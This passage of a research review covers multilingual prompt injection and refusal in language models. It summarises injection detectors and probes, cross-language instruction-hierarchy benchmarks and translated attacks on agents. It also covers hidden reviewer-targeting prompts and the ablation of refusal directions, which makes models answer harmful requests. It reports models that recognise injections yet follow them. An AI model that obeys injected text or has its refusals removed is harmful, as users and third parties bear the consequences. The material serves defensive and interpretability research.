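A detector can therefore respond to the presence of an injection or to its influence on the model. Gupta and Tembey compared five methods on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, using 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format. Three of the methods were Dong and colleagues' exposure probe, a role probe and the Jacobian lens. The other two were PIShield, which trains a linear classifier on the last token of the prompt, and Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention moves away from the trusted task. Gupta and Tembey adapted each method to their prompts and calculated separate AUROCs for successful and failed attacks.

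| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and the Jacobian lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, which may be because an obvious injection is easy for the model both to recognise and to reject. The other three methods were better at detecting attacks that succeeded, perhaps because they measure something closer to the injected text's effect on the reply. Some of the difference could also come from how the attacks were worded. To get enough successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failures with versions that told the model to treat the injected instruction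 as the controlling request. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen.

The exposure probe's overall AUROC was 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma, well below its scores on AgentDojo. The lower scores are consistent with some of the original performance having come from the structure of the conversations, but this isn't a replication because the models and prompts were different.

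*BASIS* (2026), a related study that Gupta and Tembey cite, trained one probe to detect whether an injection was present and another to predict whether it would succeed. The presence probe detected injections perfectly, but its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the probe trained on success. So even if a presence detector transfers well from English to Chinese, a detector of successful attacks may not.

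### Registering an injection and obeying it

Dong and colleagues use the term "knowledge–action gap" for a mismatch between what a model represents internally and what it does. Probes on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3-8B had almost the same AUROC, 0.977 and 0.976, but attacks succeeded in 1.5% of the runs where Kimi-K3 encountered them and in 24.1% of those where Qwen3-8B did. Kimi-K3 was tested in fewer of the attack settings. When the researchers repeatedly rewrote injections until they worked, the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.999 on 500 successful attacks against Qwen3-8B.

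The signal seems to come from pretraining. Probes on the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which had not yet been trained as assistants, scored 0.964 and 0.945 on the unseen settings. Dong and colleagues suggest that later training does not reliably connect this signal to the models' behavior.

The shortcuts complicate this account, because a probe that relies partly on position in the conversation doesn't show that the model has detected the injection. The models' written output is better evidence. Qwen3-8B often recognised the risk in its reasoning and still didn't defend against it, as the first section described. Chen and colleagues also found this pattern, without using a probe, when they asked 15 models to classify web pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on them. Of the injections that a model followed, it had identified 74.15% as attacks in the classification test. Claude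 Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, and GPT-5.5 on 1.97%. A model that detects an injection when asked to look for one may miss it while doing another task, so some of these cases could be failures to detect the injection rather than failures to resist it.

Dong and colleagues narrowed the gap without retraining the model. When their probe's score passed 0.5, they started the agent's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injections, and did the same for the next three turns. On the hardest settings, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero in Qwen3.5-27B. Adding the passage at every turn worked about as well against attacks, but Qwen3-8B then completed only 54.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69.1% when they used the probe to choose when to add it.

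For this defence to work in a second language, the score would have to cross 0.5 at the right moments, and the passage would have to change the agent's response to a Chinese injection as much as its response to an English one. The English–Chinese AUROCs don't measure either of these.

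## Behavioural tests of injection when instructions are in the same or different languages

To test whether a model resists a Chinese injection as well as an English one, researchers can give it the same two conflicting instructions in various combinations of languages and check which one it follows, without looking at its activations. In a benchmark that varies only the languages, an instruction's language affects how often models follow it, and most models handle conflicts slightly better when the two instructions are in different languages. Tests on agents are harder to interpret, and their results differ on whether translating an attack helps the attacker.

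### A benchmark of conflicting instructions

Moon and colleagues built XIH-Bench, a set of 78,894 test cases for the instruction hierarchy. In three settings, a system instruction conflicts with the user's, a system instruction conflicts with text from a tool, or the user's instruction conflicts with text from a tool. Each instruction can be in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi or Chinese. That makes 36 ordered pairs, because an English instruction that should override a Hindi one is a different test from the reverse. The conflicts come from four domains:

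| Domain | Higher-priority instruction | Lower-priority instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-following | Use a particular format | Use an incompatible format |
| Task execution | Translate a passage into Korean | Answer a question about the passage |
| Safety | Grant access only if given the right code | Grant access without the code |
| Persona | Introduce yourself as one character | Introduce yourself as a different character |

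Some models do badly in a language even when nothing conflicts. To allow for this, Moon and colleagues also ran each task without the lower-priority instruction and calculated a Hierarchy Compliance Rate:

HCR = (score with the conflict) / (score without it)

If a model scores 0.80 without a conflict and 0.48 with one, its HCR is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60, which means it has kept 60% of its original performance.

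The team tested 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The average HCR was 45.2% for conflicts between system and user instructions, 56.1% for system and tool, and 60.9% for user and tool. HCR varied much more between models, from about 20% for Qwen3-30B to about 97% for GPT-5. Larger models did better in the GPT family, but size made little difference in the Llama family, and Qwen3-30B did worse than Qwen3-4B.

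### Some languages carry more weight

The table shows HCR for six of the models. A high number on the left means the model usually follows instructions in that language when they should take priority. A low number on the right means instructions in that language are hard to override when they should not take priority.

| Model | English should win | Hindi should win | Chinese should win | English should lose | Hindi should lose | Chinese should lose |
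|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.1 | 97.6 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.9 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 84.6 | 89.2 | 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0 | 59.7 | 55.7 | 57.8 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.5 | 54.5 | 47.1 | 50.9 | 54.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 25.2 | 18.7 | 27.5 | 19.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 36.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 31.7 | 46.0 | 33.6 |

GPT-5 scores so close to the maximum that language hardly matters. Among the other five models, English is the strongest of the six languages in the higher-priority position in three, and the hardest to override in four. Whatever makes a model follow English instructions well therefore works against the hierarchy when the English instruction comes from a lower-priority source. Across all 13 models, HCR averaged 60.9% when an English instruction should have overridden a Hindi one, and 50.6% with the languages reversed.

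Hindi instructions are often easy to override, but part of this effect comes from how HCR is calculated. When an English system instruction conflicted with text from a tool, changing the tool text from English to Hindi raised Mistral-Small's score under conflict from 18.3% to 50.0%. Its score without a conflict stayed at about 89%, so the model did resist the Hindi text better. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same change raised HCR from 58.1% to 85.4%, but the score under conflict barely moved (38.6% to 39.8%). HCR rose because the model's score without a conflict fell from 66.4% to 46.5%.

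In Qwen3-30B, Chinese is the strongest language in the higher-priority position, at 25.2% compared with an average of 20.1% for the others. Moon and colleagues also describe it as harder to override, at 19.9% compared with 21.2%. They attribute both differences to Qwen's specialisation in Chinese. They find a similar advantage for German, Spanish and French in Mistral-Small, whose developer emphasises European languages. They suggest that English may likewise be strong in most models because it dominates their training data.

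Their full results only partly support this explanation. In Qwen3-30B, Chinese is harder to override than the average for the other languages only because Hindi raises that average. Without Hindi, it is 19.6%, slightly below the figure for Chinese. The clearest Chinese advantage is in two smaller Mistral models, which specialisation in European languages wouldn't predict. In Ministral-14B, HCR was 37.3% when the Chinese instruction should have been followed, against an average of 31.5% for the other languages, and 26.7% when it should have been overridden, against 33.6%. Ministral-8B shows the same pattern.

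Other languages also outperform English in the safety domain, which most resembles a real attack. For the six models in the table, Hindi was the strongest higher-priority language there (54.0%, against 50.2% for English), and Chinese was the hardest to override (45.2%, against 49.0%). A developer therefore can't assume that an English system prompt protects best against injections just because English does best on average.

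### Why a change of language might help

HCR was 3.0 percentage points higher on average when the two instructions were in different languages than when they were in the same language. Moon and colleagues call this the language boundary effect. It appeared in 12 of the 13 models and in all 15 language pairs, ranging from 2.2 to 4.0 points across the pairs.

Most of the effect comes from conflicts between a user and a tool, as in an indirect injection. In these conflicts, HCR was 62.0% when the user and tool text were in different languages and 55.7% when they were in the same one. In the other two settings, the difference was between 1 and 2 points. When the user wrote in English, average HCR was 54.6% against English tool text, 58.3% against Chinese and 64.8% against Hindi.

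GPT-5 is the exception. Its HCR was about one percentage point lower when the instructions were in different languages, mainly because it fell from 96.2% to 93.4% on conflicts between system and user instructions.

The effect might seem to follow from weaker comprehension. If a model understands Hindi poorly, it will often ignore a Hindi injection, and an English-speaking user will benefit. But an overall weakness in one language can't explain the whole effect. Suppose HCR depends on three things:

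HCR(u, l) = a_u + b_l + c·[u ≠ l]

Here a_u is the strength of the higher-priority language u, b_l is how easily a model overrides the lower-priority language l, and c is a bonus that applies only when the languages differ. For English (E) and Hindi (H), the two same-language conflicts average

½(a_E + b_E + a_H + b_H)

The two cross-language conflicts, English over Hindi and Hindi over English, have the same average plus c. Any general weakness in Hindi cancels out because each language appears once in each position. A regression that controlled for both languages, the model, the setting and the domain still found a benefit of 2.4 points. It excluded the safety domain, which lacks the necessary comparisons.

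Moon and colleagues suggest that a change of language helps the model keep the two sources apart. Instructions in different languages may produce more distinct activity inside the model and so interfere with each other less. They cite earlier work in which models followed the hierarchy better when every token was explicitly marked with its source. They present their explanation as a hypothesis and did not test the mechanism.

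Some of the results fit this explanation poorly. The benefit was 4.1 points for conflicts over format and 3.1 for conflicts over the task, but there was none for persona conflicts, which also involve two sources. The size of the effect also doesn't track obvious differences between languages. English and Hindi use different scripts, as do English and Chinese, but the effect is largest for English and Hindi and tied for the smallest for English and Chinese.

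The regression would not rule out two other explanations either. Models might understand a language less well when the surrounding text is in another one. Deng and colleagues' experiments make this plausible, since a Spanish context lowered the activation of Korean and French features on nouns in those languages. Alternatively, two instructions in one language may be easier to confuse because they share words. A request for three bullet points and a request for five numbered points share many words when both are in English, but far fewer if one is in Chinese. This would also explain why the effect is largest for format rules.

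To separate these explanations, researchers could reword one instruction so that it shares few words with the other but stays in the same language. If compliance rose as much as it does with translation, shared wording would be the likely cause. They could also ask the model to restate the lower-priority instruction to check whether the model understood it. Ye and colleagues' role probes could be used to test whether a model represents a command less like a user's request when the command is in a different language from the user's.

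Whatever the cause, the effect offers little protection. An attacker who can guess the user's language can write in it. Even when the instructions were in different languages, average HCR in conflicts between user and tool was only 62.0%.

### Translated attacks on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a small Google DeepMind test of attacks that target an agent's tools. The researchers used an automated search to find English injections that made an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 send a user's passport number to an attacker, then translated them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation lowered the success rate for 74% of the injections, especially those that had worked best in English. Some weaker attacks succeeded more often after translation, especially in Chinese.

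The language boundary effect would predict the overall drop, but the drop could also come from how the team found the attacks. The search had selected English wordings that worked well on this model. Almost any rewording, even in English, would probably weaken the best of them, while the weakest had more room to improve. Shi and colleagues describe the results as a baseline, not a systematic study, and they don't compare translation with English paraphrases.

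*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) includes this kind of control in a test of guards, which are models that check an agent's tool calls. It translates the user's request into languages such as German, Turkish and Amharic, and separately rewords it in English in six ways, from adding typing errors to making it polite. A placebo condition changes only the spacing. If translation affects a guard more than any of these changes does, the language itself probably matters.

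How well a defence works can also depend on the language of the attack. Google tested a defence called spotlighting, which inserts a special token into untrusted text every eight characters and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. Shi and colleagues found that it works mainly by breaking words into unfamiliar pieces. They expect it to work less well in Chinese and Japanese, because one character can carry the meaning of a word and eight may hold a complete instruction.

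### Agents that work in several languages

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025), an agent benchmark, found the opposite of the Gemini result. The team translated four English benchmarks into 11 languages, including 400 prompts from a security benchmark in which attackers try to misuse an agent's tools. With GPT-5-mini, attacks succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% on average in the other languages. The gap was 14.6 points with GPT-5-mini and 8.8 points with Qwen-2.

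The cause of this gap is unclear because MAPS is inconsistent about what was translated. It describes the adversarial prompts as preserved exactly in one place, but attributes the successful attacks to direct translations in another. If the attacks stayed in English, MAPS tested English injections against users who write in other languages. If the attacks were translated, the user and the attacker shared a language. The agents' tools and documents stayed in English in either case.

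The XIH-Bench results for GPT-5-mini point in the same direction as MAPS under both readings. When a user's instruction conflicted with tool text, the model's HCR was 97.9% if both were in English. It averaged 91.5% when only the tool text was in English, and 93.5% when both were in the same non-English language. The language boundary effect is an average, and in this model it doesn't offset the loss of an English user instruction.

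Hofman and colleagues also translated every prompt back into English before the agent saw it, and attacks then succeeded 40.4% of the time. They conclude that translation errors alone can't explain the gap. But the model was reading only English in this condition, and attacks still succeeded 7.7 percentage points more often than with the original English prompts. About half of the gap therefore seems to come from wording changes during translation, and at most the other half from how the model handles other languages.

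In *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026), by contrast, English attacks seem to have been the most effective. Rassul and Rashid put injections in English, Arabic, Kurdish and a mixture of English and Kurdish into the AgentDojo environments. They added traps to the agents' tools, such as fake tools that no legitimate task requires, and recorded how often an agent set one off. The table shows the percentage of attacks that raised an alarm.

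| Language of the attack | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.3 | 42.2 | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Arabic | 39.1 | 35.9 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Kurdish | 34.4 | 39.1 | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| English and Kurdish | 32.8 | 39.1 | 26.6 | 26.2 |

An alarm means that the agent called a suspicious tool or passed it an unapproved value. An agent can do this without completing the attack, so these are not success rates. In Llama and DeepSeek, the language made almost no difference. The traps react to what the agent does, so the alarms don't depend on how the model represents the attack. Two ordinary text classifiers that Rassul and Rashid tested for comparison flagged nearly all Kurdish and Arabic content, including harmless text.

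Smaller or more specialised tests don't resolve the disagreement. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) reports successful attacks in 5 of 16 English cases, 1 of 16 Tamil cases and 5 of 15 cases in Tanglish, a mixture of Tamil and English. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between English and Tamil about one time in six.

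In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) tried to make translation systems answer questions instead of translating them. For Czech–Ukrainian and Japanese–Chinese translation, they compared input in the expected source language with input in English. When the attack was a simple instruction placed before the question, it succeeded against general-purpose language models 23 percentage points less often in English. Commercial online translators did worse with English input in most attack formats, but part of their lower score came from output in the wrong language, which doesn't necessarily mean that the attack succeeded.

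These rates are hard to compare because the studies translate different parts of the task. Shi and colleagues translated only the attack, while Hofman and colleagues translated the user's prompt. Developers who localise an agent may also translate its tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise that translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. The testers had to decide case by case which names in the code a programmer working in each language would translate.

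An agent may also take different steps in a task when the text is in another language, as Qwen3-8B did in Dong and colleagues' Chinese version of AgentDojo. If an agent never opens the email containing the injection, the attack fails without testing the agent's resistance. Success rates should therefore include only runs in which the agent encountered the attack.

Many tests still use only English. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 56 hand-written attacks on coding agents, uses English for its tasks, attacks and judging prompts, and lists this among its limitations.

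Scientific peer review would be a good setting for a cleaner comparison. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Ten of them demanded a positive review, seven in identical words. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), such instructions can reach the model even when people can't see them, for example as white text on a white background. The machine-learning conference ICLR now treats them as research misconduct. Researchers could hide one instruction in the same manuscript in several languages and compare the resulting scores. Only the language and wording of the injection would change, while the paper, the reviewer's prompt and the agent's route would stay the same.

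### Equal rates can have different causes

Even a perfectly controlled comparison would reveal little about whether two languages share internal features. An injection succeeds only if the model understands it, chooses to follow it and manages to carry it out. The success rate is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(understands) × P(follows, if it understands) × P(carries out, if it follows)

Suppose a model understands 95% of English injections, follows 30% of the ones it understands and carries out 95% of the ones it follows. Attacks then succeed 27% of the time. In a low-resource language, the model might understand only half of the injections but follow 57% of the ones it understands. If it still carries out 95% of the ones it follows, the success rate is again 27%, although the model is almost twice as likely to follow an injection it understands. If it followed 30% in both languages,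 the rate in the low-resource language would be 14%, and the model would look safer there only because it understood fewer injections.

Studies of jailbreaking have found signs of this problem. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a study of Indian languages, warns that apparent robustness in low-resource languages may partly reflect a weaker ability to generate text. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, conclude from tests in four African languages that poor translations make attacks less successful. In work on injection, Shi and colleagues similarly warn against mistaking a model's failure to follow instructions for security. A model may therefore become easier to attack in a language as its understanding of that language improves.

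Equal rates can also come from a shared step outside the model. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents that could use a translation tool. They used it more than any other tool in every benchmark the study had adapted from existing ones, typically translating a task into English and planning in English before answering. When the researchers removed the tool, agreement between languages fell in the three models that relied on it heavily. Those agents had behaved consistently partly because they were reading English each time, which doesn't require shared features for the original languages.

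Average rates can also hide differences between individual attacks. Suppose 30% of attacks succeed in each of two languages. If the same attacks succeed in both, an attacker who can try either language also succeeds 30% of the time. If completely different attacks succeed, the combined rate is 60%. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measured this combined rate for harmful requests to agents and found it significantly higher than the rate in any single language. Researchers who test injections could report the same figure. A combined rate close to the single-language rates would suggest that the languages share weaknesses, but it wouldn't prove that they share features. Two separate mechanisms could fail on the same attacks, just as Zhang and colleagues' English-only and Chinese-only models learned much the same procedure with no components in common.

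Unequal rates don't prove that the mechanisms are separate, either. In the simplified refusal example, all three languages used one feature, but its value in the low-resource language was too small to trigger a refusal. A shared feature for the authority of a source could fail in the same way. The model might also follow English instructions more often because it represents their content more strongly, even if it gives their source the same authority in every language.

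To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to change something inside the model. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) did this for tool choice. In a small test with ten pairs of tools per language, directions derived from English requests changed which tool a model selected when the request was in Chinese, Japanese, French or Spanish. A similar experiment on authority could derive a direction from English cases in which a model correctly puts the user above a tool, then add it in Chinese cases where the model gets this wrong. If the model then followed the user and could still read the tool's output, the direction would have a causal effect in both languages.

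## Interventions on refusal: one direction for many languages, and where it fails

When researchers remove a single refusal direction, found with English prompts, several models start answering harmful requests in German, Chinese and Arabic as well as in English. The same models answer most harmful requests in Yoruba even without this change. Researchers disagree about why refusal fails in languages like Yoruba, and about whether harmful requests in those languages involve the English direction at all.

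### Finding the direction and testing it

Andy Arditi and colleagues developed the method on English prompts in 2024, and Wang and colleagues extended it to other languages. As a formula, the refusal direction is

r_{i,l} = v_{i,l}(harmful) − v_{i,l}(harmless)

v_{i,l} is the mean activation at token position i and layer l. The index i covers only the last few positions, between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply. Llama-3.1-8B has five such positions and 32 layers, which gives 160 candidate directions.

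To choose one, they remove each candidate in turn and measure how far a refusal score falls:

Refusal score = log Σ_{t∈R} p_t − log Σ_{t∉R} p_t

p_t is the probability that the reply starts with token t, and R is a short list of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I" in English or "Ich" in German. If those tokens have a combined probability of 0.9, the score is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A negative score means that the model will more likely start some other way. They also reject any candidate whose removal changes the first-token probabilities by a KL divergence of more than 0.2, because it probably affects more than refusal.

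Removing the chosen direction means subtracting each activation's projection onto it, the operation that Deng and colleagues used on language features. Researchers do this at every layer and token position. Adding the direction means shifting the activations at a single layer. With r̂ as the direction scaled to length 1 and α as the strength, the shifted activation is

x' = x + αr̂

Removing the direction tests whether refusal depends on it, and adding it tests whether it is enough to produce a refusal. Both tests need controls, because a model that can no longer write coherent text also stops refusing, and a strong enough push towards refusal makes a model turn down harmless requests too.

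### An English direction in 13 other languages

Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse by using Google Translate to translate English prompts into 13 other languages. Its test set has 572 harmful prompts per language. They translated each response back into English and used the WildGuard classifier to label it as a refusal or compliance. The table shows compliance rates in six of the languages before any intervention.

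| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Removing the English refusal direction made the models answer far more harmful requests in every language in which they normally refuse. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma already complied with 57% of harmful requests, removing the direction raised compliance to 87%, so it had been producing some of the refusals there.

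Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusal directions from German, Chinese and Thai. When they removed any one of these directions, compliance in the other safety-aligned languages approached or exceeded 90%. The effect therefore did not depend on using an English direction, whereas in the steering experiments of Schut and colleagues, vectors built from English sentences worked best.

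Adding a refusal direction from English, German or Thai had the opposite effect and brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The effect was again weaker in Yoruba, where adding the English direction in Gemma lowered compliance from 58% to 28%.

A refusal direction can transfer well to other languages even if the model often fails to refuse in the direction's source language. Llama answered 29.2% of harmful requests in Korean, yet a Korean direction worked in other languages. Yoruba directions transferred poorly, except to some extent in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba.

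The direction seems to be specific to a model. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words across a whole passage instead of writing from left to right. A refusal direction transferred between English and Chinese within LLaDA but had no effect in a left-to-right model. Languages can therefore share a refusal direction because one network learned them together, even if no refusal direction is common to all models.

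### How wide the gap is

Yoruba is an extreme case, but the gap also appears among European languages that use the Latin alphabet. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested 12 of these languages with 1,400 harmful prompts each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the prompts in English, 33.7% in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 3.3%, 7.4% and 5.6%. Most of the experiments on refusal directions used models closer in size to the 8B version, so they may overstate the problem for larger models.

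The gap also varies between models of similar size. In the six low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, Gemma-2-9B refused 70.3% of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B 32.5% and Qwen2.5-7B 28.8%. The models still refused harmful requests much more often than harmless ones, of which they refused an average of 9.8% in these languages.

### Poor separation or a shifted score

According to Wang and colleagues, refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages, which is why one direction works in many of them. They attribute the gap to harmful and harmless requests lying closer together outside English, so the model often fails to distinguish a harmful request clearly from harmless ones.

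They measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance from the prompts in its own group and b its average distance from those in the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the two groups form tight clusters that are far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. In Llama, the average score was 0.50 for English but only 0.22 for German, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.24 for Thai.

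Yoruba doesn't fit this explanation. Its silhouette score in Llama was 0.32, well above German's, although Llama answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen showed the same reversal. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's harmful prompts form a compact cluster, which raises the score even though they are poorly separated from the harmless ones. If so, we can't use the silhouette score to predict how well a model will refuse.

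Aziz and colleagues consider the explanation incomplete. Their direction still separates harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they argue that the model often encodes the difference, but too weakly to trigger a refusal.

The two findings are compatible because a silhouette score depends on distances across every dimension of the activation, while AUROC along a direction depends only on positions along that direction. Suppose an activation has 100 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a group, and the means of the harmful and harmless groups differ by 4 in just one of them. Two prompts from the same group are typically about 14.1 apart, and two from different groups about 14.7. The silhouette score is then about 0.04, which looks like almost complete overlap, but the AUROC along the dimension where the means differ is 0.998.

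Interventions support the idea of a weak signal. When Aziz and colleagues added increasing amounts of the refusal direction, refusal of harmful requests in low-resource languages recovered, but it peaked at a larger amount than in high-resource languages. Wang and colleagues took a model's mean activation on harmful requests it had answered and subtracted its mean activation on those it had refused. When they subtracted this difference from the activations on answered requests, the model still answered at most 25% of them in any of the six languages tested. Activations on the answered harmful requests also lay between those on refused and harmless requests, as expected if the signal were weakened.

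If the signal is only shifted, adjusting the threshold should help. Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. They added the refusal direction when the classifier judged a request harmful and removed it otherwise. Selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, averaged 54.5 points in the low-resource languages, compared with about 34 without intervention.

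Many failures remained. Some harmful requests still got an answer after the researchers added the direction, and in some settings the harmful and harmless scores overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. The frequency of each problem varied by model, so the main cause is probably a weak signal in some cases and missing information in others.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, the model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

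These high starting points make the effect of removing a direction hard to compare. Removing the English direction raised compliance by 75 percentage points in Belarusian but by only 7 in Tajik, where it couldn't have risen by more than 8. Ivanova therefore divides the increase by the largest increase possible:

Δ = (c_post − c_base) / (1 − c_base)

c_base is the compliance rate before the intervention and c_post the rate after it. For the English direction in Belarusian, this gives

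Δ = (0.998 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247) = 0.751 / 0.753 ≈ 1.00

so removing the direction eliminated almost every refusal. The table gives Δ for each pair, calculated from Ivanova's compliance rates.

| Direction from | Tested on English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.93 |
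| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction works in all four languages, and the Belarusian one works well everywhere except in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions from the two strongly misaligned languages, Bashkir and Tajik, don't reliably change refusal in any language, including their own.

The conclusion mostly holds for Bashkir, since removing its direction left English almost unchanged and had a small effect in Belarusian. It is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. These effects are much weaker than the English direction's, but far larger than chance would produce with hundreds of prompts.

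The values in the two right-hand columns need caution because the formula divides by a small number. In Tajik, the model initially refused only about 46 of 572 requests, so a few changed responses visibly change Δ. The −1.30 for Bashkir corresponds to a fall in compliance of only 15.7 percentage points, from 87.9% to 72.2%. This is still a real effect in the wrong direction, since removing a refusal direction shouldn't produce more refusals.

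One possible reason for the poor directions is that the model refused too few prompts to estimate them well. Before estimating a direction, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful prompts with a negative refusal score, so that the activations would relate to refusal. Ivanova followed their procedure. In the version of PolyRefuse that Aziz and colleagues describe, each language has 260 harmful prompts for training. If the filter kept about the same share of prompts as the model refused in Ivanova's test, around 31 would remain in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik, compared with the 128 that Wang and colleagues used. Directions estimated from so few examples would be noisy even if the model had a good mechanism for refusal.

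Comparing languages at a single layer could also miss a signal that appears earlier or later in some of them. Ivanova took the directions at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was nearly at right angles to the English one (a cosine of about −0.01). But the Bashkir signal was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around layers 20 to 25.

Adding the English direction is a clearer test because it doesn't depend on how often the model already refuses. Compliance fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Adding the English direction can therefore make the model refuse in Bashkir and Tajik, although harmful requests in those languages seldom move it along that direction by themselves. The test used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the model would also start refusing harmless ones.

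Ivanova tested one model on machine translations, which she checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. She was least confident about the Bashkir translations. If a request lost its harmful meaning in translation, the model's answer to it would count as a failure to refuse.

### Four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to a shared refusal direction. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then wrote a second version of each question to suit local usage and culture. The team compared activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B but did not intervene in any of the models.

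For each language, they calculated a difference vector in the same way as the other studies, then measured how much of the English one, r_en, reappears in the other language's, r_ℓ:

Retained component = 100 × (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

This equals 100 times the cosine between the two vectors, multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. A language can therefore score 10% if its vector points the same way as the English one but is a tenth as long, as in the two-number example, or if the two vectors are equally long but nearly at right angles. A negative value means harmful prompts score lower on the English direction than safe ones. The table shows the results for the literal translations.

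| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeds 10%. The culturally adapted questions gave similar figures, including 27.7% for Swahili in Llama. In every case except Swahili in Llama, the cosine with English was between −0.15 and 0.15, so the vectors differ mainly in direction. Aziz and colleagues describe a different pattern, in which the signal keeps its direction but loses strength. The Swahili vector in Llama differs from the English one in both direction and length, with a cosine of 0.46 and about 59% of the length.

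Oppong and colleagues conclude that models have no universal representation of harm that covers these languages. They describe their evidence as correlational and recommend activation patching as a next step.

They also found that, after a harmful question in one of the four languages, the models assigned an average probability of about 1% to a set of standard refusal phrases. But a model can refuse in other words, and without the same figure for English it's hard to tell how low 1% is. The outputs show that the models also often had trouble understanding the questions. When asked in Twi how to make an offensive joke, Qwen apologised in French and said that the question seemed to be in Wolof. Mistral offered in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods. The team cites this as evidence that it understood the request and still didn't refuse, but their own notes on the example record only a limited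 understanding.

### Why the results conflict

Two of these results can't both hold for the same prompts and the same layer. Aziz and colleagues also tested Amharic in Llama-3.1-8B, and their direction ranked harmful requests above harmless ones far more often than chance in every language. But Oppong and colleagues' −7.4% implies that harmful Amharic prompts score below safe ones on average. Differences in method must explain at least part of the conflict.

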